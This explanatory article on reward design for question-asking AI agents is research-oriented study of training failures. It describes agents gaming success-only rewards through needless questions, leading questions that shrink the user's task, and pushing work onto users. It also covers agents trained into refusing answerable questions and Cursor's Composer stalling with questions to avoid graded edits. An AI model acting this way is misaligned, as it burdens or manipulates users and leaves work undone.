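# Reward design for AI agents that question users: needless questions, leading questions and work passed to the user

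## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for succeeding with a user's help?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task for someone in many steps, such as searching code, editing files, running programs or changing a flight booking. Many agents can also ask their users questions. Developers improve agents partly by scoring them on practice tasks, and reward design means deciding what earns the score. That decision affects how much an agent relies on its user, as well as how many tasks it finishes. If the score depends only on whether the task succeeded, nothing in the training limits how much help the agent seeks from the user.

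### Learning from a score

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the policy is the network, which takes in the text so far and gives each possible continuation a probability. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The simplest reward is a success-only reward, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

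In Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is weighted by how its reward compares with the others. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets a weight of about +1.3 and each failure about −0.8. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the group.

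Li, Wu and Meng (2026) explain in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that standard GRPO gives the same weight to every token, or word fragment, that a model writes in an attempt. It therefore reinforces a pointless question in a successful attempt as strongly as the edit that solved the problem.

### A conversation with something hidden in it

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "fix the date bug in the billing code". The bug is that invoices issued on the last day of a month show a due date in the wrong month. The user wants new invoices to have the correct due date and wants the agent to leave the ones already sent unchanged, because customers have them on file. The user mentions none of this in the message. The hidden intent is what the user wants but has not fully said.

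Researchers usually model such a conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent makes a series of decisions without seeing the whole state it is acting on. In *CoVe* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, the hidden state consists of the user's intent and the state of the environment, which here would be the billing code with its tests and data. The agent sees only its own earlier actions and their results, and chooses its next move from that history. It can use its tools, which may reveal or change something in the environment; ask the user a clarifying question, which may reveal part of the intent; or deliver a result and stop. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as another tool the agent can call, alongside the tools for the task.

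Agents are often rewarded only at the end of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) defines a reward for every turn but uses only the final turn's, so that a program can check the result against a known answer. This is convenient, but it leaves the earlier turns unscored.

Whether the agent should ask the user depends on which half of the hidden state the missing fact belongs to. Reading the code can reveal the faulty date calculation, but not whether the user wants old invoices rewritten. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by where the missing information lay. It was in the world, within reach of tools or written policy, in 89.1% of steps, and with the user in 10.9%. The split would surely differ for other kinds of work, but it suggests that an agent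 in doubt should look for the answer itself more often than it asks the user.

### Why a program plays the user

Learning by trial and error takes many conversations. Sun and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task. If the batch counts tasks, that makes about 100,000 conversations, more than any team will find people to take part in. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) uses a user simulator, a program that plays the user, because collecting human conversations is expensive and inefficient. According to the short history in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), early simulators followed hand-written rules, with a goal and an agenda of pending actions that determined each next move. The usual simulator now is a language model with instructions.

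The usual method starts with a fully described task. Sun and colleagues had a language model shorten each description to a vague one, cutting the average for their software tasks from 194 words to 11. The agent gets the vague version, and the simulator answers its questions from the full one. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a method for making complete tasks incomplete in a controlled way. Its simulator is stricter, answering only questions about the removed information and leaving the agent to use its own best judgement on everything else.

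Real requests have similar gaps. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) collected the queries that three junior researchers typed into a research agent over two weeks. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher had to reword a query, the final wording included information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population). Three people is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to surprise anyone who has written a work request.

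A reward based only on task success doesn't account for the user's patience. A simulated user with no instructions about effort will answer the ninth question as readily as the first. Some developers have begun to address this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how rewards expanded from a single task-success signal to separate reward models as simulated users became vaguer, moodier and more individual.

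### Three ways to succeed at the user's expense

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent often optimises the objective exactly as the designers wrote it. The fault is that the written objective differs from what they wanted.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives a standard example of a proxy: passing unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, stands in for having code that works. Task success is likewise a proxy for serving the user well, but it leaves out user burden, which is the time, attention and work that the interaction requires from the user. Pu and colleagues list the drawbacks of asking questions during a long task. Each question interrupts the user, who was doing something else, and holds up the work until the user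 replies. Too many questions also reduce the user's trust. A reward based only on success doesn't account for any of this. The billing request shows three ways an agent could benefit from this omission.

The agent could ask six questions when it needs to ask only whether invoices already sent should change. The other five might be about the date format, the name of the corrected function, whether to write a new test, whether to leave a comment, and whether anyone else uses the file. These questions are needless, but each has a small chance of turning up a useful fact, and none lowers the score. *Asking What Matters* (2026) provides some evidence that current agents could ask fewer questions. It reports on a model trained to ask about vague programming tasks before the coding starts. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's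 5.1. GPT-5's extra questions may still have helped it, but the trained model achieved the same success rate with about 40% fewer.

Or the agent could ask, "Shall I just add a warning message?" A busy user may well say yes. The due dates would stay wrong, with a message saying so, and the agent would have a much easier job. A leading question is one whose wording, options or timing pushes the user toward a particular answer. Here, the push comes from the word "just". Whether the agent is rewarded for asking it depends on how success is scored. *CoVe* checks the agent's actions against the original list of requirements, so the agent would gain nothing by talking the simulated user into a smaller task. If the score comes from the user's own verdict, or from the request as it stood at the end of the conversation, the easier job counts as a success.

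In the third case, the agent writes "Please run the tests and paste the log here," although it has a terminal and could run them itself. Effort shifting means having the user do work that the agent could have done, and it can look like ordinary cooperation. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* gives the example of an airline agent that rightly asks what the customer prefers, then asks for a ticket number that its own tools could have fetched. Sun and colleagues grade questions by how much effort they demand of the user. The full task description already answers a low-effort question. A medium-effort question makes the user think, only to have to say "I don't know". A high-effort question requires the user to read documentation or search through code. On this scale, the question about old invoices is low-effort and the request for a test log is high-effort. Agents that Sun and colleagues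 trained without a penalty on effort came to ask more medium- and high-effort questions.

The three overlap somewhat, since a request for a log that the agent could produce itself is also a needless question. Reward designers still need to distinguish them, because counting questions would reveal the problem with the six questions, barely register the single request for a log, and miss the warning message entirely. Training strengthens whatever came before a success, so an agent can learn any of the three if it sometimes precedes one, even if the agent has no intention of manipulating the user.

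### The opposite fault

Agents mostly ask too few questions, not too many. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on 48 tasks after blurring or removing the goal, the context or the constraints. They ran the models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model context and carries out its tool calls). With incomplete instructions, the agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. When the goal was missing, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, partly because nobody replied to the agents that did ask. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 36.6% if each of those agents had received the full information. When constraints were missing, the agents finished the work as often as before, but every finished run broke a rule that the instructions no longer mentioned. For example,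 an agent might repair the billing code but also rewrite every old invoice, which it was supposed to leave alone.

Research agents ask even less often. Wen and colleagues removed scope, technical terms and preferences from queries all at once. Two of the three agents they tested then asked the user a question in 0.2 to 2% of runs, and the third, GPT-5.4 with search tools, did so in 12.6 to 18.1%. In most runs, the agent showed no sign of having noticed that information was missing.

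A wrong guess on a live computer system can do damage. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 instructions for maintenance jobs such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, some exact and some as loose as "the old one". Across five pairings of model and harness, the agent hit the wrong object or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The pairings asked questions in anywhere from 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The harness accounted for part of this difference. The same model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another.

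Failure to notice is only part of the explanation. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with several possible readings. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also labelled many clear ones ambiguous. When given the same questions to answer, they nearly always answered without asking for clarification, and even the model that asked most often did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers human raters find helpful. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that rewarding completion selects for agents that act. Neither team trained a model to test the idea.

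Rewarding an agent for finished work can lead it to ask too many questions or too few, probably depending on whether anyone replies during training. With no user there, a question stalls the attempt and gets no reward, so guessing is better even if the guess is right only one time in five. When a simulated user always replies, a question carries no penalty and sometimes saves the attempt.

Questions do save attempts. When Pu and colleagues removed two pieces of information from tasks in one of their test sets, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 38.7% of them within three tries, and 80.6% when it could ask the simulated user questions. Training therefore shouldn't aim to eliminate questions. Pu and colleagues describe the ideal agent as one that asks when it can expect the answer to be worth more than the interruption. For the billing code, that probably means asking one question.

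Telling a model to ask questions is not enough to make it ask useful ones. Li, Wu and Meng gave a small model clear and ambiguous questions about financial tables, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much they overlapped with the correct ones. The model scored 0.31 when it answered immediately and 0.18 when it was told to always ask something first. When it could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

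## Why does a reward for success alone lead to needless questions?

When the reward depends only on success, there is no penalty for asking a question, so the agent has a reason to ask even if the answer would only slightly improve its chance of success. Suppose the agent with the billing request writes a correct fix nine times in ten, and guesses correctly two times in three whether the user wants old invoices changed. If it asks nothing, it succeeds in 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of attempts. If it asks about the old invoices, it succeeds in 90%. A second question, about the date format, might raise this to 92%, and a third, about the name of the corrected function, to 92.5%.

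| Questions asked | Chance of success | Gain from the last question | Average reward at a price of 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | – | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.020 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.005 | 0.775 |

The average success-only reward equals the chance of success, so the agent does best by asking all three questions, even though the third turns failure into success in only one attempt in 200. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the agent does best by asking only one. Any penalty between 0.02 and 0.30 gives the same result. Below 0.02, the agent does best by asking two questions, and below 0.005, by asking all three.

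### What a question is worth

The marginal value of a question is the amount by which it raises the expected reward, and the agent gains by asking if that amount exceeds the price. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general formula for this, which in slightly simplified notation is

E_y[V(b_y)] − V(b) − C.

Here b is the agent's beliefs about what the user wants. V(b) is the reward the agent can expect if it continues without asking. After an answer y, the beliefs become b_y, and E_y is the average over the answers the user might give. C is the burden of the question. If no possible answer would change what the agent believes or does, the first two terms cancel and asking loses C.

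A success-only reward sets C to zero. The rest of the formula can't be negative for an ideal reasoner, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Such an agent never has a reason to hold a question back, since even a useless question doesn't lower its reward.

In the billing example, each question gains less than the one before, so the agent can stop at the first one that isn't worth asking. In other cases, a later question gains more. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study a shopping assistant whose user asks about "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. If four jackets are equally likely and each question rules out half of those remaining, the chance of guessing right goes from 25% to 50% to 100%, so the second question gains twice as much as the first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information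 Reasoning* (2026) calculates a question's value by assuming that the agent acts as soon as it has the answer. This is convenient but would undervalue the first question about the jackets.

The fee for asking also affects whether an agent first looks for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that has finished everything except the part that depends on a missing fact. The agent can search for the fact or ask a person for a fee, and every moment of delay counts against it. In one worked case, it asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With no fee, it would therefore ask the person first and search while it waited.

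### How quickly the value falls

Measurements on current models show a flattening similar to the one in the table. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. They capped the number of questions per task, not counting exchanges that the task's rules required, such as identity checks. With no questions allowed, the average task reward was 35.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Allowing one question raised it by 6.9 points, a second by another 3.1 and a third by another 1.2. Removing the cap added 2.8 more, bringing the average to 49.4, but agents could then ask as many questions as they liked.

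Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much burden those last 2.8 points placed on the user. They counted one unit for each question, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking. The questions that agents asked beyond the three-question cap added 1.8 points per unit, about half the average for uncapped asking. The cap is therefore better if each unit of burden should subtract more than about 0.02 from a reward on a scale of 0 to 1. A success-only reward subtracts nothing for this burden, so the uncapped agents score highest.

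The averages hide large differences between models. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Across all four kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.3 with the three-question cap and 74.4 without it, so its fourth and later questions added almost nothing to its score. A question's value depends on how well the agent chooses it and uses the reply, and a penalty per question that suits one model may be wrong for another.

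Success rates alone don't show any of this. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that deducts reward for the turns a model takes, Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 had respectable success rates but much lower rewards after costs and penalties. GPT-4.1 did well on this benchmark and had low costs, a reminder that the number of questions a model asks also depends on the task.

Agents can also change how they ask questions when told that the user's time is valuable. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and in another that the user was an executive whose time was expensive. In the executive condition, the agent's score on the tasks' checkpoints fell from 64.9% to 56%, while the gain per question rose by nearly half. The agent asked more selectively, but missed some checkpoints that further questions would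 have helped it reach.

### Questions that do harm

An ideal reasoner can ignore a useless reply, but a language model keeps it in its context. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) raised the limit on how many questions agents could ask in airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell, most clearly in the airline tasks. The paper attributes this to redundant exchanges, which clutter the context and disrupt the agent's reasoning. If so, training on success alone would eventually discourage those questions because they lower the score, but it would not discourage questions that neither help nor hurt.

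Extra questions also stop helping once the agent has asked about everything the user knows, because the user can then only reply "I don't know". In the programming tasks of *Asking What Matters*, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share that the user could answer fell.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. When GPT-6 Astra could choose whether to ask, it asked at least one question in 38% of 296 combinations of task and user. When the researchers forced it to ask in all of them, whether or not it needed to, the average number of steps rose by about a third, from 28.1 to 37.6. Task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference well within chance.

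Most training set-ups also cap the number of turns. Khebour and Krishnaswamy, for instance, refuse any question after the third. A cap limits how many needless questions the agent can ask, but doesn't make it choose better ones. With a cap of three, an agent rewarded only for success still does best on the billing request by asking all three questions.

However, the incentive to ask the third question is weak. Its gain of half a percentage point is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between successes and failures. It would take roughly 45,000 attempts with the question and 45,000 without it to distinguish a success rate of 92.5% from one of 92% by the usual statistical standard. An agent may learn to ask such a question mainly because it happened to appear in successful attempts and the reward didn't penalize it, rather than because it helps.

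### Why the same reward can leave an agent silent

The calculation so far describes the policy that would score best, but training may never find it. In group-relative training, the agent learns only from differences between attempts at the same task, so questions can affect what it learns only if some of those attempts contain one. If an agent asks a question in one attempt out of a hundred, a group of five attempts contains a question only about 5% of the time. Even then, the question must be a good one and the agent must use the answer for the attempt to do better than the others.

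Li and colleagues trained a model on their clear and ambiguous questions about financial tables, with a reward for the final answer alone. Before this training, the model had learned from example conversations but never asked for clarification in testing. Afterwards, it asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones, and its answers scored 0.683. A version with additional rewards for asking at the right time and for useful replies asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions, and its answers scored 0.795. Rewarding only the final answer therefore failed to produce the policy that gave better final answers.

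Models' early attempts at asking questions are often too poor to earn any reward. Some models wrote a question and then made up the user's answer. Others restated the query instead of asking about it. In both cases, the simulated user had nothing to respond to. Rewarding good questions doesn't solve this alone, because there are no questions to compare when every attempt in a group lacks one.

Group-relative training can also make an agent lose a habit it already has. Khebour and Krishnaswamy started with a model that had learned to imitate an ideal questioner, which asked only as many questions as it needed to identify the jacket. They then trained the model by reinforcement, with +1 for the right object, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 off for each question, equivalent to a penalty of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000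 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more, and its average reward had fallen from 0.938 to 0.881.

The 0.1 penalty for asking a question doesn't explain this. With two jackets left, a guess has an expected reward of zero, while another question would identify the right one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point to how the method assigns credit, since every question in an attempt gets the same amount, whether useful or redundant. An agent's starting habits and luck, as well as the reward, can therefore affect whether it ends up asking too much or too little.

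### Charging for the user's effort

In November 2025, Sun and colleagues published the most direct test of how a success-only reward affects an agent's questions. They built UserVille, a training environment with simulated users, and a training method called PPP, for "productive, proactive and personalized". They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In the first, the agent reads a bug report and names the functions that need editing. In the second, it answers research questions by searching a collection of documents.

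The language model that shortened the requests had instructions to keep at most one key detail. One research question asked where an author had worked as a biotechnologist in Nepal, and identified him by his career in two countries, an article with eight co-authors and the article's funder. The vague version asked only which company had employed an author who had worked in Nepal. The missing details affected performance on the bug reports, where agents trained without any chance to ask had an F1 score of 64.50 with full descriptions and 44.11 with vague ones. F1 combines the share of the functions an agent named that were right with the share of the right functions that it named.

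Each time the simulated user answered a question, it also graded the effort as low (the full description had the answer), medium (the user couldn't or wouldn't answer) or high (the answer had to come from elsewhere). The reward had three parts:

- The first was for task success.
- The second concerned effort, with a bonus of 0.05 if all questions were low-effort, a penalty of 0.1 for each medium-effort question and a penalty of 0.5 for each high-effort one.
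- The third concerned the user's preferences. One simulated user wanted no questions at all, another wanted at least three, and another answered only multiple-choice questions.

The published formula clips each attempt's total reward to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing it with the group's average. A fully successful attempt already has 1, so the bonus adds nothing to it. A failed attempt can't go below 0, so penalties lower the total only when the attempt has earned something. Leaving preferences aside, one high-effort question halves the reward for a success and two reduce it to 0. Where a task is simply right or wrong, a high-effort question therefore lowers the expected reward unless it at least doubles the chance of success.

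Sun and colleagues penalize questions that are hard or impossible to answer, rather than applying a fixed penalty to every question or turn, so low-effort questions carry no penalty. If the full billing request had specified a date format and a function name, an agent trained with this reward would still have no reason to leave out the second and third questions.

The training curves show the effect of the effort reward. With all three parts of the reward, the average number of questions per session on the bug reports rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions increased throughout, medium-effort ones increased and then declined, and high-effort ones stayed rare. In a comparison run without the effort reward, the harder questions kept increasing, so Sun and colleagues call that agent "lazy". That run still included the preference reward, so we can't tell from it what a reward for success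 alone would have done.

In a preliminary experiment, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions per session with neither the penalties nor the bonus, and 2.39 of them were good. With only the penalties, it asked 0.81, nearly all of them good. With both the penalties and the bonus, it asked 1.10, of which 1.02 were good. Leaving effort out of the reward thus added about 3.6 questions per session compared with the full reward, and more than half of the additional ones were bad. This is the clearest sign in the work that an agent asks needlessly when asking carries no penalty. However, about 1.4 of the additional questions per session were good, so the penalties may have suppressed a few that were worth asking.

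### Did the poor questions hurt success?

Sun and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, with and without the two rewards for the user's benefit, and tested them on 488 vague bug reports and 100 vague research questions. The scores are averages over 20 kinds of simulated user.

| Training reward | Bug reports: task score | Bug reports: proactivity | Research: task score | Research: proactivity |
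|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Success and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Success and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| Success, effort and preferences | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that agents without the effort reward waste questions on the wrong things, and that this may lower their task scores. The bug report results don't show this drop. The success-only agent scored about the same (56.77) as the agent with the full reward (56.26), even though their proactivity scores were 33 points apart. On the research questions, the agent with the full reward scored 1.2 points higher, a small margin on 100 questions.

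This suggestion is supported by the agent rewarded for success and preferences, which scored about three points lower than the agent with the full reward on both tasks. But it also scored lower than the success-only agent, which had no effort reward either. The preference reward could be responsible, since it trains an agent to adapt to users who want three questions, or who want questions only at the start. Overall, poor questions seem to have done little harm to success. This makes them harder to get rid of, because a reward for success alone doesn't penalize a question that leaves the result unchanged.

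A low proactivity score can reflect burdensome questions, wrong guesses or a mixture of the two. The score is the percentage of sessions that Sun and colleagues class as low-effort. They grade each session by its most demanding question, so a session with ten easy questions counts the same as a session with one. They also class a session as high-effort if the agent received a vague request, asked nothing and got the answer wrong, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

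Sun and colleagues write that proactivity declined notably during success-only training, but the agent's proactivity score on the bug reports ended only 1.25 points below the base model's, and on the research questions it was 2 points higher. The task score on the bug reports had risen by 18 points, which should have left fewer sessions where the agent gave a wrong answer without asking a question. Since the proactivity score still stayed about level, sessions with demanding or unanswerable questions probably became more common. Separate figures for the two kinds of high-effort session would show whether they did.

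The agent with the full reward learned to ask questions when it needed to. On vague bug reports, the share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100%, while it stayed low when the description was complete. The agent also learned to ask more when repairing code, a task it had not been trained on. On 100 vague repair tasks, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.1 to 1.8 during training, and the success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36. With complete descriptions, the success rate on repairs fell from 0.558 to about 0.530.

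How much effort the agent appeared to demand also depended on which model simulated the user. The same agent had a proactivity score of 75.55 with GPT-5-Nano, the simulator used in training, 89.45 with GPT-5 and 74.85 with GPT-4o. Each simulator gave its own answers and rated the effort they required.

### People's judgement of the trained agent

Sun and colleagues then had 33 participants work on programming tasks with the trained agent, its untrained base model and GPT-5. Participants could answer an agent's questions and inspect its code changes, and they filled in a questionnaire after each session. They judged the trained agent's number of questions "about right" in 79% of cases.

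The trained agent asked participants more high-effort questions than the other two did, although its training had penalised such questions. This may be partly because it asked more questions overall, since participants complained that the base model and GPT-5 often started coding too early without asking. But they also complained that the trained agent's questions could be excessive, too general or repeated, and that it sometimes got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail it had asked for. When a simulated user says "I don't know", the agent loses 0.1 and the simulated user is ready for the next question, but a real person has to spend time on the repeated questions.

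The participants earned $5 per task, or about $30 an hour, which may have made them more patient than people doing their own work. They also didn't try the success-only agent, so the study can't show how much the effort reward reduced their burden, only that much of it remained.

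## When does asking become a way to avoid being graded?

When asking a question replaces work that might lose points, it can raise an agent's score even if the reply is useless. In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reported that its coding agent, Composer, had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits.

### How Composer learned to ask

Cursor trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users, which removes the need to simulate them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. Because the cycle is so short, almost all the training data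 comes from the version being trained, but a bad habit can also reach users within hours.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Cursor wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But Composer also put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that meant "the incentive never reverses". They write that editing rates fall sharply if nothing is done. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the behaviour.

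Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, the quirk or the change. It also doesn't separate needless questions from useful ones in its account, so part of the fall in editing may have been an improvement.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. The case only partly supports them, because the users' reactions went into a reward that favoured the questions, and the developers had to notice the problem and fix it. The questions might even have improved some of Cursor's own measures. In a test of updates to Composer 1.5, the company reported that edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If the edit figure is a share of the edits made, an agent can raise it by skipping risky edits, and users' answers to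 its questions wouldn't necessarily count as dissatisfied follow-ups.

### A small model of the incentive

This model is a reconstruction, much simpler than any reward Cursor is likely to use. An accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If the user accepts an edit with probability p, the expected reward for editing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half, so the agent then has a higher expected reward if it asks. *TIAR* (2026), a method for teaching language models to say "I don't know", derives the same threshold from the same three rewards.

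Suppose a user wants the billing code moved to a new date library, and the agent has a 40% chance of producing an edit that the user accepts. Editing earns an average reward of −0.2, and asking earns 0. If the user's reply leaves the chance at 40%, asking again still has the higher average reward, however many questions the agent has already asked. This is one way an incentive to ask might never reverse.

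Cursor had already used a similar reward for Tab, its system for suggesting a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these values, the best policy is to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more complicated version of this reward, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies about as many accepted suggestions as before. Showing nothing does little harm in Tab, because the programmer can keep typing. But when Composer asks a question instead of editing, the user still has an unfinished task.

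### Why editing could keep falling

In the small model, an ideal agent would still make every edit that was more likely than not to be accepted, so the editing rate would fall and then level off. A steeper decline could come from how the agent learns.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, study a similar choice, between answering a question and declining. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one loses a fixed penalty and declining earns 0. They prove that training can push a model towards declining everything, including questions it can answer. This can happen if answering every question would lose points on average and the decision to answer depends on something all the questions share. Failures on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it gets almost no signal to start again. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting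 from the original model, also weakens at that point.

Che and colleagues tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions of a kind it usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training set, the median stayed at 1.000. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the median fell as quickly in a single run but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

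During such a collapse, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. If something similar happened to Composer, the problem would have been visible in its editing rate but not in its reward.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in training Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon refused every question, which left no differences in reward to learn from. The paper attributes this to the many early groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and refusals, in which refusals always scored higher.

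Under their remedy, declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. Together with a first stage of training that partly rewards correct answers alone, this raised the share of correct answers from 34.9% to 42.7%, though wrong answers also rose, from 11.5% to 16.7%. Cursor couldn't easily copy this with live users, who normally see only one attempt at each request.

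Unlike declining to answer, asking a question may bring in useful information. These experiments therefore make a runaway fall in editing plausible, but they do not establish that this is what happened at Cursor.

### Three possible repairs

The table shows the average reward that the agent's first turn receives under three changes to the small model. The agent has a 40% chance of acceptance if it edits at once. A useful question raises the chance to 90%, and a useless one leaves it at 40%.

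| Reward | Edit at once | Useful question, then edit | Useless question, then edit | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 off for each question | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Final outcome carried back | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Final outcome carried back, unfinished task scores −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

With a penalty of 0.3 for asking, the agent edits at once. This ends the stalling, but the agent also skips a question that would have more than doubled its chance of success. With a penalty of 0.1, it goes back to asking, whether or not the question is useful. A penalty of c lowers the threshold for editing from one half to (1 − c)/2.

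Even this may not work in group-relative training once edits have become rare. If seven of eight attempts ask a question and one makes an edit, dividing by the standard deviation gives the edit a weight of about +2.6 if the user accepts it and −2.6 if not. These weights are the same for any charge below 1, so the threshold for editing stays at a one-half chance of acceptance. Che and colleagues derive the general result for penalties on wrong answers. The problem may not affect Composer, since Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main training run without this division.

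**Carrying the outcome back.** Each question now receives the reward for the edit that follows it. A useful question earns 0.8, and a useless one earns no more than editing at once. But a conversation without an edit has no outcome and still scores 0, so when no question would help, the agent does best by asking until the user gives up.

Grading a question by its outcome also means waiting for that outcome. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect this to take several hours on longer tasks. By then, Cursor may have replaced the version of Composer that asked the question.

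Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the final outcome also gives little information about which turn went wrong. For that model, Cursor added feedback on individual turns. It inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint. In Cursor's example, the mistake is a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The method could presumably target needless questions too, if developers could reliably identify them.

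Scoring unfinished tasks as failures closes the remaining loophole, because a conversation of only questions now scores −1. This works best when the outcome also counts toward the scores of earlier questions. Otherwise, only the last question receives the −1 and the earlier ones still score 0.

But the agent now has a higher expected reward for almost any edit than for none. Even an edit with a 5% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.9, compared with −1 for no edit. Cursor would not want such edits, and it tests Composer separately on ambiguous requests and on questions where the agent should leave the code alone. If an unfinished task scored −0.3 instead, the agent would edit only when the chance of acceptance was above 35%. The developer would also have to exempt conversations that properly end without an edit, such as those where the user only wanted an explanation.

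Whether an agent gains by stalling also depends on how the reward is scaled. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a method for training coding agents on long tasks, requires the agent to submit its work explicitly and gives zero to attempts that run out of turns. If a failed attempt also scores zero, the agent gains nothing by stalling. In the small model, a rejected edit scores below zero, so the agent can do better by stalling and taking the zero.

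Carrying the outcome back is the best of the three at separating useful questions from useless ones, but it needs a score for unfinished tasks to stop the agent from stalling. A small penalty for asking could then discourage a useless question before an edit that the agent would have made anyway. It is not known whether Cursor did any of this.

### Broken tool calls

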